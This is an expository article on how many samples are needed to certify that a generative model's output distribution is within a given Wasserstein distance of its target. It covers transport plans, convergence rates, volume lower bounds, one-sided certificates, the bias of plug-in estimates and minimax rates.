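# How many samples certify that a generative model is close to its target in Wasserstein distance

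## What it means to certify that a model's outputs are close to a target

A generative model turns random numbers into outputs, such as photographs, sentences or the positions of the atoms in a molecule. In the standard formulation, which *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) applies to generated training data, the model is a function G applied to a random input z. G and the distribution of z together determine the model distribution Q, a probability distribution over outputs. We can't observe Q directly, but we can draw n samples from it and put weight 1/n on each. This gives the empirical distribution, a discrete approximation of Q.

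A generative model's outputs follow a distribution Q, which should match a target distribution P. A natural claim about the model's quality is that Q is within ε of P, usually in the Wasserstein distance W1. The number of samples needed to prove this depends on the number of coordinates d in each output, on how much is known about P and, more than one might expect, on what counts as proof.

### Distance as the cost of moving mass

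Wasserstein distance goes back to a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781: how to move a pile of earth into a pit with the least effort. The modern version, due to Leonid Kantorovich, works with couplings. A coupling of Q and P is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x alone follows Q and y alone follows P. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe it as a plan: it fixes how much of the mass at x goes to y. W1 is the average travel under the cheapest plan, and W2 averages squared travel and then takes the root:

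$$W_1(Q,P)=\min_{\gamma}\int \|x-y\|\,d\gamma(x,y),\qquad W_2(Q,P)=\min_{\gamma}\Big(\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\gamma(x,y)\Big)^{1/2}$$

where γ ranges over all couplings.

Suppose Q and P each consist of ten parcels of mass 0.1 on a line. Q has five parcels at 0, three at 1 and two at 4. P has four at 0, three at 1 and three at 3. One plan for turning Q into P moves both parcels at 4 to 3 and one parcel from 0 to 3. The total distance is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 units, an average of 0.5 per parcel.

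Is there a cheaper plan? Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality settles it. The theorem equates W1 with the largest difference in mean that any 1-Lipschitz function shows between the two distributions, a 1-Lipschitz function being one whose value never changes by more than the distance moved. Let f take the values 0, 1, 3 and 2 at the points 0, 1, 3 and 4. Its mean is 1.2 under P and 0.7 under Q. The gap of 0.5 matches the cost of the plan, so no plan can be cheaper and W1 is exactly 0.5. (W2 is about 0.84. Squaring makes long hauls expensive, so the best plan for W2 carries one parcel from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 3.)

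Any transport plan gives an upper bound on W1, and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound. One badly matched 1-Lipschitz statistic can therefore refute a claim of closeness, but matching many such statistics does not establish it. In the example, the ordinary averages are 1.2 and 1.1, which look fairly close, but their difference is only a fifth of W1. A proof that W1 is below ε guarantees that every 1-Lipschitz statistic matches to within ε, including those nobody thought to check.

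### Why total variation will not do

A more familiar measure is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) explains that this is also a transport problem. Total variation is the least mass that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves. Two point masses a small distance ε > 0 apart therefore have total variation 1, although their Wasserstein distance is only ε.

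The plug-in estimate of a distance is computed with the empirical distribution in place of Q. When outputs are continuous, this estimate doesn't improve with more samples in total variation. The empirical distribution gives probability 1 to the set of n observed points, while any continuous distribution gives that set probability 0, so the total variation between them is 1 for every n. In Wasserstein distance, the plug-in estimate converges to the true value as n grows.

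Changing the test statistic does not make total variation usable either. Deng, Li and Wu (2017) point out in *Wasserstein Identity Testing* that even testing whether a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is uniform would take infinitely many samples in this metric (they use the L1 distance, which is twice total variation). A distribution spread over a billion randomly chosen points in the interval is at total variation 1 from uniform, yet its samples look uniform until one of them repeats.

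On a space of diameter D, W1 is at most D times the total variation, so closeness in total variation is the stronger claim there. On an unbounded space, two distributions can be close in total variation and still have very different means. *Assessing the quality of denoising diffusion models in Wasserstein distance* (Arsenyan, Vardanyan and Dalalyan, 2025) shows this by taking an exponential distribution with mean 1 and moving a little of its mass very far out. With 1 percent of the mass placed near 10,000, total variation is at most 0.01, but the mean rises to about 101. W2 is always at least the difference between the two means, so a small W2 rules out such a change.

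### Targets with a formula and targets with data

Sometimes P is specified exactly, so only Q is unknown. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 language models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 textbook distributions, such as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computed W1 between each set of draws and the requested distribution.

Some targets in physics are specified by a formula but hard to sample. At equilibrium, a molecule's configuration x follows the Boltzmann distribution, with density exp(−U(x)/kT)/Z, where U is the energy, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. A computer can evaluate U, but Z is an integral over all configurations that is generally infeasible to compute, and drawing samples is slow. *Looking Under the Streetlight* (Olsson, Noé and colleagues, 2026) puts the time step of a simulation at around 10⁻¹⁵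 seconds and the time a molecule takes to move between its stable shapes at anywhere from a microsecond to a second, so simulating one such move takes at least a billion steps. Good samples from the target P can therefore be scarcer than samples from the model, even when the formula for P is completely known.

When P is a distribution of photographs or text, it has no formula and is known only through m data points. Model samples take little computing to generate, and enough of them determine Q almost perfectly, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about P that remains with only m data points. A certificate against a sampled target also depends on where the sample came from. Olsson and colleagues describe a model, trained on nanosecond-scale simulations, that produced molecular states found in neither the training nor the test data. These states counted as hallucinations by the usual standard,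 but much longer simulations later confirmed that they were physical.

### Two ways to be wrong

A certificate is a procedure that takes the samples and either passes the model, declaring that W1(Q,P) < ε, or does not. The probability of passing a bad model, one with W1(Q,P) ≥ ε, must be at most δ, say 5 percent. This bound must hold for every bad Q, because we don't know in advance which Q we have. The probability is over the draw of the samples, with Q fixed, so a pass at δ = 0.05 does not mean that the model is 95 percent likely to be good.

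The procedure can also fail a good model. A procedure that fails every model has a false-pass probability of zero, so a cap on that probability is worthless without a cap on the probability of failing a good model.

Ordinary goodness-of-fit tests are poorly suited to certifying closeness because they presume that Q equals P and look for evidence against it. Liu and Gandy warn in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) that a failure to find such evidence may only mean that the test was weak. A poor model can therefore pass when there are few samples. With very many samples, the test can reject a good model over a trivial flaw. Zhao and colleagues tightened their significance threshold to 0.01 so that minor deviations would not become failures with 1,000 draws. A certificate calls for an equivalence test, which presumes that Q and P differ by at least a set margin and passes the model only if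 the data rule that out. The idea is older than modern generative models, and *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (2026) traces a version with a trimmed Wasserstein distance to Munk and Czado in 1998. *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance* (2015) describes an equivalence test for Gaussian distributions, in which the estimated distance must fall below the threshold by enough to allow for its random error.

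A measured distance without that margin is not a certificate. *Sampling Boltzmann distributions via normalizing flow approximation of transport maps* (Rehman and Friesecke, 2026) proves that for a molecule of N atoms and any ε > 0, there is a normalizing flow (an invertible neural network with a computable output density) whose outputs are within ε of the Boltzmann distribution in W2, in all 3N coordinates. This existence theorem does not establish whether any particular trained network is close. The paper's numerical check on alanine dipeptide, a small standard test molecule, used a flow trained on just two angles and computed a distance of 9.21 degrees between 1,000 generated and 1,000 simulated points. Part of any such distance is sampling noise, which would be present even with a perfect model, and the paper gives no error probability for the figure.

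Every certificate also has to assume something about how far outputs can stray. Suppose a model puts a millionth of its mass ten million units away from where it belongs. W1 is then about 10, but 1,000 samples will miss the misplaced mass 99.9 percent of the time. A similar example exists for any sample size n. The simplest assumption that rules out such cases is a bounded output space, such as pixel intensities between 0 and 1.

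How strict a given ε is depends on the diameter of that space. The unit cube in d dimensions has diameter √d, so W1 between two distributions on it is at most √d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, which gives a diameter of about 55. Brightening every coordinate by 0.0018, less than half a step on the usual 256-level scale, moves the image by 0.1. A bound of 0.1 is therefore loose for a single number between 0 and 1 but extremely strict for an image of this size. The 9.21 degrees is a little under 2 percent of the diagonal of a flat square of 360 by 360 degrees.

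### Four tasks that go by the same name

People use "certifying" for at least four different jobs.

| Task | Result | What must hold with probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A distribution Q̂ | W1(Q̂,Q) ≤ ε |
| Distance estimation | A number | The number is within ε of W1(Q,P) |
| Identity test (P specified) or two-sample test (P sampled) | Pass or fail | Pass if Q = P, fail if W1(Q,P) ≥ ε |
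| Tolerant test | Pass or fail | Pass if W1(Q,P) ≤ ε/2, fail if W1(Q,P) ≥ ε |

Learning is the most ambitious task and does not use P. *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti, 2026) gives a method that also bounds its own error. The method divides the output space into regions, computes a confidence interval for the mass in each, and then searches among the distributions compatible with all the intervals for the one furthest from its approximation, Q̂. On a 50-dimensional dataset, this gave a W2 bound of 0.5, while earlier bounds for the empirical distribution exceeded 11 at the same confidence. If P is specified, then by the triangle inequality W1(Q,P) is at most W1(Q̂,P) plus the learning error.

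The identity test satisfies the first half of the definition of a certificate, because it rarely passes a model at distance ε or more. But it is only required to pass a model that matches P perfectly, and no trained network does. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) points out that such tests guarantee nothing when the two distributions are close but not identical. An identity test can therefore fail an excellent model every time and still meet its guarantee. The tolerant test is required to pass any model within ε/2 of P, so only models between ε/2 and ε are left without a guarantee.

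When P is known, a solution to a harder task also solves the easier ones. An estimate of Q accurate to within ε/5 gives the distance from Q to P with the same accuracy. Accepting the model when this estimated distance is below 3ε/4 gives a tolerant test, which is also an identity test. An easier task therefore needs no more samples than a harder one, up to a constant factor in ε. Whether it needs fewer depends on how much must be learned about Q.

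Detecting that Q differs from P takes far fewer samples than learning what Q looks like. Ignoring geometry, suppose that P spreads its mass evenly over a million cells. Among 5,000 samples from P, we expect about 12 pairs to share a cell. If Q spreads its mass evenly over only half of the cells, we expect about 25 pairs, which is enough to reveal the difference even though at least 99.5 percent of the cells remain unseen.

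Counting coincidences doesn't work for a tolerant test because it can rank a worse model above a better one. A model that matches P except for 1 percent of its mass, which sits in a single cell, is much better than the model that lost half the cells, yet it produces around 1,250 coincident pairs, fifty times as many. A tolerant test must determine how much mass is misplaced and, in Wasserstein distance, how far, which is close to estimating the distance itself. For total variation on a finite set of outcomes, Canonne and colleagues describe tolerant testing and distance estimation as essentially equivalent once the pass and fail thresholds differ by a constant factor.

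## How fast samples approach the distribution they come from

Let Qₙ be the empirical distribution of n independent outputs from a model with distribution Q. We can compute the distance from Qₙ to the target P, but we want the distance from Q to P. By the triangle inequality, these distances differ by at most W1(Qₙ,Q). This sampling error varies from one sample to the next, so the basic theorems bound its average, E W1(Qₙ,Q).

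### The rates

For every distribution Q on the unit cube in d dimensions and every n ≥ 2,

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(Q_n,Q)\;\le\;C_d\cdot\begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{n} & (d=1)\\ \sqrt{(\log n)/n} & (d=2)\\ n^{-1/d} & (d\ge 3)\end{cases}$$

where the constant C_d depends only on d. Under these rates, halving the error takes four times as many samples in one dimension and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many in ten.

Richard Dudley proved the rate for d ≥ 3 in 1969. According to Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, he also proved that the average error is at least a constant times n^(−1/d) when Q has a density, so the rate can't be improved in that case. Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Gábor Tusnády found the two-dimensional rate in 1984. Weed and Bach extended the theory to other spaces and to W2, replacing d with an intrinsic dimension.

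The one-dimensional rate has a short proof. W1 between two distributions on a line is the area between their cumulative distribution functions (Panaretos and Zemel give this formula in their review). At any point t, the share of samples below t has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), so the average gap between the two curves is also at most 1/(2√n). For distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, the average area between the curves has the same bound. With 25 samples, the average error is therefore at most 0.1.

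Samples from even a simple distribution may approach it no faster than n^(−1/2). Fournier and Guillin's *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) gives the example of a Q with half its mass at each of two points. If the points are a distance 1 apart, the share of samples at one of them typically misses one half by about 0.4/√n, and that much mass has to move between the points. The same limit on the rate applies whenever Q splits into separated clusters, however smooth each cluster is. In the two-point example, W1 equals the misplaced share and W2 equals its square root, so with 10,000 samples W1 is about 0.004 but W2 is about 0.06.

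On an unbounded space, the same rates hold if the tails of Q are light enough. For W1, Fournier and Guillin require the average of |x|^q to be finite for some q > 2 when d is 1 or 2, and for some q > d/(d−1) when d ≥ 3. (In two dimensions, their general bound has log n where the bound on the square has √log n.) A finite third moment is therefore enough in every dimension, and *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) assumes one. With heavier tails, the error comes mostly from rare, distant outputs that the sample missed. For a density that falls off like |x|^(−q−d), Fournier and Guillin show that the error is at least of order n^(−(q−1)/q). In three dimensions with q = 1.25, this is n^(−0.2), much slower than n^(−1/3).

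### The upper bound: nested grids

Any transport plan from Qₙ to Q gives an upper bound on W1, so a proof of the rate only has to exhibit a reasonably good plan. Chewi and colleagues build one from nested grids. Halve every side of the cube to get 2^d cells of side 1/2. Halve again to get 4^d cells of side 1/4, and continue down to grid J, whose 2^(dJ) cells have side 2^(−J). Write Δⱼ for the total error in the cell masses of grid j, that is, the sum of |Qₙ(C) − Q(C)| over its cells C. The plan then works from the finest grid upwards:

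1. Inside each cell of grid J, match as much of Qₙ's mass to Q's mass as possible. None of it travels farther than the diameter of a cell, √d·2^(−J).
2. Some cells now have unmatched mass from Qₙ and others have unmatched mass from Q. Each kind adds up to Δ_J/2.
3. Match what you can of this leftover mass inside the larger cells of grid J−1, then of grid J−2, and so on up to the whole cube. The mass that finds its match in grid j−1 amounts to at most Δⱼ/2 and travels at most √d·2^(−(j−1)).

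Adding up the costs gives the multiscale inequality:

$$W_1(Q_n,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\Big(2^{-J}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}2^{-j}\,\Delta_j\Big)$$

(Chewi and colleagues have an extra factor of 2 in front of the sum, which we avoid by keeping track of the halves.) The inequality holds for any two distributions on the cube, and we have not yet used the fact that Qₙ is a random sample. Its weights reflect how far mass must move to correct a misallocation, so a misallocation between large cells gets more weight than one between tiny neighbouring cells.

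Now use the randomness. The number of samples in a cell C has a binomial distribution, so the average of |Qₙ(C) − Q(C)| is at most √(Q(C)/n). Summed over the 2^(dj) cells of grid j, this is largest when all the cells have equal mass, which gives E Δⱼ ≤ √(2^(dj)/n). Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(Q_n,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\Big(2^{-J}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{J}2^{\,j(d/2-1)}\Big)$$

and we may choose J freely. The sign of d/2 − 1 determines the rate.

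In one dimension the exponent is negative. Finer grids contribute less and less, so we can let J go to infinity, and the bound comes to about 2.4/√n. (The area argument gave 0.5/√n, so the grids lose a factor of nearly five.)

In three or more dimensions the exponent is positive, so each finer grid adds more to the bound than the one before. Refining the grid still lowers the total bound until the cells are about n^(−1/d) wide, when there are about as many cells as samples. Both parts of the bound are then of order n^(−1/d).

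Suppose we draw 2²⁰ samples (about a million) in ten dimensions. The grid with one cell per sample has only J = 2, so its cells have side 1/4 and diameter 0.79. We can't reliably learn from these samples how Q is arranged at scales below a quarter of the cube's width. In the sum, the coarse grid contributes 1/64 and the fine grid contributes 1/4, which is 94 percent of the total.

In two dimensions, the borderline case, every grid contributes the same 1/√n. There are about ½ log₂ n grids before the cells are small enough to stop, so the method gives log n/√n, which is too large by a factor of √(log n). Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády removed this factor with a delicate argument. Chewi and colleagues present a simpler one by Sergey Bobkov and Michel Ledoux, which compares Qₙ and Q frequency by frequency instead of cell by cell. The squares of the contributions from different scales then add up,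 as they do for independent errors, so log n contributions of 1/√n total √(log n)/√n.

For unbounded spaces, Fournier and Guillin divide the space into shells whose radii double, apply the grid argument in each shell, and add a term for moving mass between shells. *Quantitative p-Wasserstein bounds for empirical measures on manifolds* (2026) uses the same idea on curved spaces of infinite diameter. According to the paper, a single cut-off radius with a bound on the tail beyond it would not give a sharp rate.

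### The lower bound: volume

When Q is uniform on the cube, a volume argument shows that the true error cannot be much smaller than the estimate from the grids. The argument applies to any n points x₁, …, xₙ with any weights, so even a perfect arrangement of points cannot make the error much smaller.

Let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of the n points. This function is 1-Lipschitz and equals 0 at each of the points, so W1 is at least the average of f under Q. In other words, W1 is at least the mean distance from a uniform random point to the nearest xᵢ. To be within r of some xᵢ, the random point must land in one of n balls of radius r. Their total volume is at most n·v_d·r^d, where v_d = π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2+1) is the volume of the unit ball. The probability that f exceeds r is therefore at least 1 − n·v_d·r^d. Integrating this from r = 0 up to the radius where it reaches zero gives

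$$W_1\;\ge\;\int_0^{(n v_d)^{-1/d}}\big(1-n v_d r^d\big)\,dr\;=\;\frac{d}{d+1}\,(n v_d)^{-1/d}$$

For this bound to be no larger than ε, we need

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{v_d}\Big(\frac{d}{(d+1)\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{d}$$

In ten dimensions v₁₀ = π⁵/120 ≈ 2.55, so ε = 0.1 requires (9.09)¹⁰/2.55, or about 1.5 billion points. Random samples need more because they are less evenly spread than well-placed points. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, quotes a limit theorem of Harald Luschgy and Gilles Pagès that in effect replaces the factor d/(d+1) with Γ(1+1/d), which raises the number to about 2.4 billion.

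The table extends the calculation to other dimensions. Its third column uses Fournier's explicit constants to give a number of samples that is enough for any Q on the cube. The last column repeats the volume bound with ε set to a tenth of the cube's diameter √d, because a fixed ε of 0.1 becomes stricter relative to the diameter as d increases.

| d | Needed for ε = 0.1 (uniform Q) | Enough for ε = 0.1 (any Q) | Needed for ε = 0.1√d (uniform Q) |
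|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 101 | 270,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 7,600 | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 140 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 15,000 |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁶² | 8 × 10¹⁰⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3,072 | 10^6,537 | 10^9,353 | 10^1,180 |

Scaling ε with the diameter greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but that number can still grow exponentially with d. If ε is a fraction r of the diameter, the volume bound on n grows roughly like (0.24/r)^d, which is 2.4^d for r = 0.1. The bound barely restricts n once r is above 0.24, which fits the fact that a single point at the centre of the cube is within 0.29√d of the uniform distribution.

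The last row has the dimension of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. Photographs are very different from uniform noise, so these numbers don't predict how image models will behave. They do show that a guarantee covering every distribution on the cube is infeasible in this dimension, so any usable guarantee must use some further property of Q.

The volume bound applies to the empirical distribution and any other distribution on n points. It doesn't show that the uniform distribution is hard to learn, since anyone who guesses that Q is uniform has no error. Chewi and colleagues prove a minimax bound that covers every method of estimating Q from n samples. For d ≥ 3 and n ≥ 8, any such method has an average error of at least (2n)^(−1/d)/16 for some Q on the cube. Their proof uses distributions on 2n grid points arranged in n pairs, with a quarter more than an even share of the mass on one point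 of each pair and a quarter less on the other. With only n samples, most pairs yield too few observations to tell which point is heavier. Because the constant 1/16 is small, the bound is vacuous in ten dimensions at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.01 it requires about 45 million samples. The rate n^(−1/d) is the best possible for learning an arbitrary Q.

### Small error bars around a large bias

The average error shrinks slowly in high dimensions, but the variation around that average does not. Suppose we replace one sample by another. This moves mass 1/n by at most the diameter D of the space, so W1(Qₙ,P) changes by at most D/n, whatever P is. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent variables that no single variable can change by much, then gives

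$$\Pr\Big(\big|W_1(Q_n,P)-\mathbb{E}\,W_1(Q_n,P)\big|\ge t\Big)\;\le\;2\exp\big(-2nt^2/D^2\big)$$

The standard deviation is at most D/(2√n), which depends on the dimension only through D. Weed and Bach prove the one-sided version for W1 and for the square of W2, with P = Q and the diameter scaled to 1.

A perfect model in ten dimensions, with Q and P both uniform on the cube, has a true distance of 0. With 10,000 samples, however, the volume bound implies that the plug-in distance W1(Qₙ,P) is at least 0.33 in every run. Its standard deviation from run to run is at most 0.016, so someone who repeats the evaluation a few times will see nearly the same number each time and may report it with a tiny error bar, even though the number is almost entirely bias. Averaging over more runs narrows the error bar but doesn't reduce the bias. Within this approach, only a larger n reduces it, and in ten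 dimensions ten times as many samples lower the volume bound only from 0.33 to 0.26.

McDiarmid's inequality needs a bounded space. For unbounded spaces, Fournier and Guillin prove tail bounds that depend on how fast the tails of Q decay. If the average of exp(γ|y|^α) over y drawn from Q is finite for some α > 1 and γ > 0, and d ≥ 3, the probability that W1(Qₙ,Q) exceeds a small x is at most C·exp(−c·n·x^d). This bound becomes small only once n is well above x^(−d), so the number of samples needed is again exponential in d. Fournier and Guillin don't give values for C and c, so the bound shows how the probability scales with n and x but can't provide a number for a certificate.

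### The direct certificate

The triangle inequality, a bound on the average error and McDiarmid's inequality together make a certificate. Let Bₙ be any proven upper bound on E W1(Qₙ,Q). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$W_1(Q,P)\;\le\;W_1(Q_n,P)\;+\;B_n\;+\;D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the plug-in distance, the expected sampling error and an allowance for fluctuation. If we pass the model only when this sum is below ε, a model whose true distance from the target is at least ε passes with probability at most δ. When P is also known only through samples, we must add the sampling error and a fluctuation allowance for those samples. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) bounds the gap between empirical and true W1 in this way, with separate allowances for its two samples.

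The certificate needs a numerical value for Bₙ, so a rate with an unspecified constant is not enough. Fournier worked out the constants by optimising the known grid arguments. His neatest results measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. In that norm, the average W1 error on the unit cube is at most 3.72·n^(−1/3) for d = 3, 2.09·n^(−1/5) for d = 5 and 1.82·n^(−1/9) for d = 9, and the constant approaches 2 as d grows. For Euclidean distance on the cube, the bounds are √d times larger. The constants for W2 are slightly larger than those for W1 (1.87 for d = 9), but the difference vanishes in high dimensions.

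These constants matter because a factor in the distance becomes its d-th power in the number of samples. In ten dimensions the Euclidean bound is 5.73·n^(−1/10), about 7 times the volume bound, which accounts for the whole gap between 1.5 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ in the table. Fournier estimates that his constants for the coordinate norm are at worst 5.6 times too large when d ≥ 4. Even if the full factor of 5.6 could be removed, the sample size in ten dimensions would fall by a factor of 30 million and still be more than 10 billion. With 10,000 samples, Bₙ is 2.3, while the largest possible distance between two distributions on the cube is 3.2.

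For a one-sided guarantee, though, we can drop Bₙ altogether. Let f be the 1-Lipschitz function whose mean differs most between Q and P, so that the difference equals W1(Q,P). The plug-in distance is at least the difference that this same f shows between Qₙ and P, and the average of that difference over samples is exactly W1(Q,P). The plug-in distance therefore overestimates the true one on average. It can fall below it only through bad luck in the sample mean of one function, which varies by at most D. Hoeffding's inequality for sample means then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

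$$W_1(Q,P)\;\le\;W_1(Q_n,P)\;+\;D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This certificate needs no constants from convergence theory, and its margin shrinks like 1/√n in every dimension. It works well on the interval from 0 to 1, where 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05 give a margin of 0.039. A perfect model of the uniform distribution has an average plug-in distance of 0.010, so the certified bound is about 0.05.

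The margin is also small enough in ten dimensions, at about 0.0001 with 1.5 billion samples. But the plug-in distance still includes sampling error, and for a perfect model of the uniform distribution it stays above 0.1 until n reaches at least 1.5 billion. With fewer samples the certificate is still valid, in that it rarely passes a bad model, but it fails every model of this target, including the perfect one. A sharper analysis of the plug-in distance cannot change this, though a better estimate of the true distance might.

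If the target is known only through m data points, the same argument works with the distance between the two empirical distributions, and 1/n in the margin becomes 1/n + 1/m. The plug-in distance then also includes the data's sampling error. It also becomes hard to compute, because finding the exact distance between two distributions on M points each means solving a linear program with M² variables, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ for 1.5 billion points.

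### Bounds computed from the data

Sometimes we need to bound W(Q̂,Q) itself for a learned distribution Q̂, for instance because Q̂ will stand in for Q in later calculations. Worst-case values of Bₙ are then very wasteful, because they allow for a Q spread over the whole cube even when the samples plainly sit in a small part of it. Figueiredo and colleagues, whose method of regions and confidence intervals came up earlier, let the data rule out such distributions:

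1. A separate training sample, of 5,000 points in the real-data experiments, goes through k-means clustering, which places the centres of M − 1 regions. One further region covers everything else in the cube.
2. A fresh sample of N points determines how much mass Q̂ puts on each centre. Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals bound the true mass of each region, and each interval is wide enough that all M hold together with probability at least 1 − β.
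3. The search for the worst distribution within those intervals is an optimisation program. It charges mass for the farthest point of its region, and it requires the plan to leave as much mass as possible in its own region.

The training sample must be separate because the intervals are valid only for regions chosen without looking at the points being counted. The full program has binary variables and often ran past a ten-minute limit once M reached 100 in two dimensions or 500 in 100 dimensions. A relaxed version with one binary variable takes a few minutes at most and typically gives bounds 10 to 30 percent larger for a similar number of regions.

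The paper compares its bounds with what it calls the Fournier bound, which uses Fournier's constants plus a fluctuation term and applies to the empirical distribution of all N points. The table below gives the W2 results for the full program on real data scaled to the unit cube, with M = 100 and β = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the diameter of the cube.

| Dataset | d | N | Data-dependent bound | Fournier bound | Diameter |
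|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-turbine emissions | 11 | 31,733 | 0.76 | 2.96 | 3.32 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 50 | 125,064 | 0.53 | 11.77 | 7.07 |
| OCTMNIST (medical images) | 784 | 92,477 | 6.92 | 58.87 | 28 |

On MiniBooNE and OCTMNIST the Fournier bound is larger than the diameter, so it holds for any two distributions on the cube, and improving on it there is not much of an achievement. Half the diameter is a fairer comparison, because we can guarantee it without any data by putting all the mass at the centre of the cube. That is 1.66 for the emissions data, 3.54 for MiniBooNE and 14 for OCTMNIST. The new bounds are about half of this for the emissions data and OCTMNIST and less than a sixth of it for MiniBooNE, so the data improve the guarantee in all three cases. Still, the OCTMNIST bound of 6.92 is a quarter of the largest possible distance, which is far too large to certify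 that an image model is good.

In synthetic experiments with Gaussian data, the bound tightens as the variance falls, while the Fournier bound does not change because it does not depend on Q. In 100 dimensions, the improvement over the Fournier bound reaches a factor of nine for Gaussian data but only about four for uniform data. In very low dimensions with extremely large samples, the Fournier bound can be tighter. At N = 10,000, the bound first falls as the number of regions M grows, because the regions shrink, and then rises, because each region has fewer samples and a wider interval.

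The volume bound also limits this method, because it applies to any distribution on M points, not only to samples. If Q is uniform on the ten-dimensional cube, every distribution on 100 points is at least 0.52 from it in W1. A valid bound of 0.1 would require at least 1.5 billion regions, and even more samples to estimate their masses.

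## Estimating the distance itself

The methods in the last section that yield a usable bound approximate the whole distribution Q, and in high dimensions any such approximation can require exponentially many points. But a certificate requires only W1(Q,P), and a single number sometimes takes far fewer samples to estimate than the distribution behind it. *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (Liang, 2019) mentions a classical example, the integral of a squared density, which is strictly easier to estimate than the density itself.

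In the worst case, estimating W1 takes as many samples as learning Q, up to a logarithmic factor.

The error has to be additive, meaning the estimate is within ε of the true distance. Do Ba, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) point out in *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Earth Mover's Distance* that no number of samples can guarantee an estimate to within, say, 10 percent of the true distance, because such an estimate would have to be exactly 0 when Q = P and positive for every other Q, however close to P.

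### When the worse model gets the better score

The plug-in distance overestimates the true distance on average, by an amount that depends on the model Q. We therefore can't correct the estimates by subtracting the same constant from each, and the bias can differ enough between models to reverse their ranking.

Let P be the uniform distribution on the 3,072-dimensional unit cube, so a typical sample is a 32 by 32 colour image of pure noise. A perfect model has Q = P. A collapsed model always produces the same uniform mid-grey image, with every coordinate equal to 1/2. We draw 50,000 samples from each model and compute the plug-in distance to P.

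For the collapsed model, all the mass sits at the centre of the cube, and W1 is the average distance from the centre to a random point. Each coordinate contributes 1/12 to the average squared distance, which totals 256, so W1 is about 16. This is also the true distance, because a single sample fully determines this model.

For the perfect model, the squared distance between a sample and an independent random point of the cube averages 3,072/6 = 512, a distance of 22.6. For a typical point, the squared distances to the samples have a standard deviation of about 10, so the smallest of 50,000 is only about four standard deviations below the average, which gives a distance of 21.7. Every transport plan must move mass at least that far on average, and pairing samples and points at random moves it 22.6, so the plug-in distance is about 22.

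So the perfect model scores 22 and the collapsed model scores 16. Repeating the experiment will not change the order, since the standard deviation from run to run is at most 0.12. No feasible increase in n will change it either, since a large-deviation estimate shows that the perfect model's score would drop to 16 only with more than 10¹⁷⁰ samples.

One repair is to measure the bias and subtract it. Chizat, Roussillon and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence*, study such a correction for a smoothed version of squared W2. In one variant, they take the distance between the model's samples and the target's samples, then subtract half the distance between two batches from the model and half the distance between two batches from the target. Applied to plain W1 in our example, with P also represented by samples, this gives about 22 − 11 − 11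 = 0 for the perfect model and 16 − 0 − 11 = 5 for the collapsed one. This ranks the two models correctly, but a procedure that passed every model with a corrected score below 6 would pass the collapsed model, which is at distance 16. The correction subtracts 11 from the collapsed model's score even though that score has no bias.

### The minimax rate

The minimax rate determines whether some other function of the samples could do better, because it describes the average error of the best possible procedure on the worst Q.

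Liang considers distributions on the unit cube, in two or more dimensions, whose densities have β bounded derivatives (in a sense that also covers fractional β). The best possible error for W1 is at most a constant times n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), and at least a constant times

$$\frac{\log\log n}{\log n}\;n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}$$

The upper bound comes from learning both distributions and computing the distance between the two estimates. For densities that are only bounded, β = 0 and the power of n is n^(−1/d), the same as for learning. The exponent is better for smoother densities, but it is still the same for learning and for estimating the distance.

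In certification, the target P is often specified exactly and may be very simple, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Liang remarks that the result still holds when P is known to be the uniform distribution, so the difficulty comes from Q alone.

Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, independently proved a lower bound of order

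$$(n\log n)^{-1/d}$$

for W1 in three or more dimensions, and for W2 in five or more, without assuming that the distributions have densities. According to their paper, the best earlier lower bound was of order n^(−3/(2d)). That had left open the possibility of an estimator that needs only about (1/ε)^(2d/3) samples.

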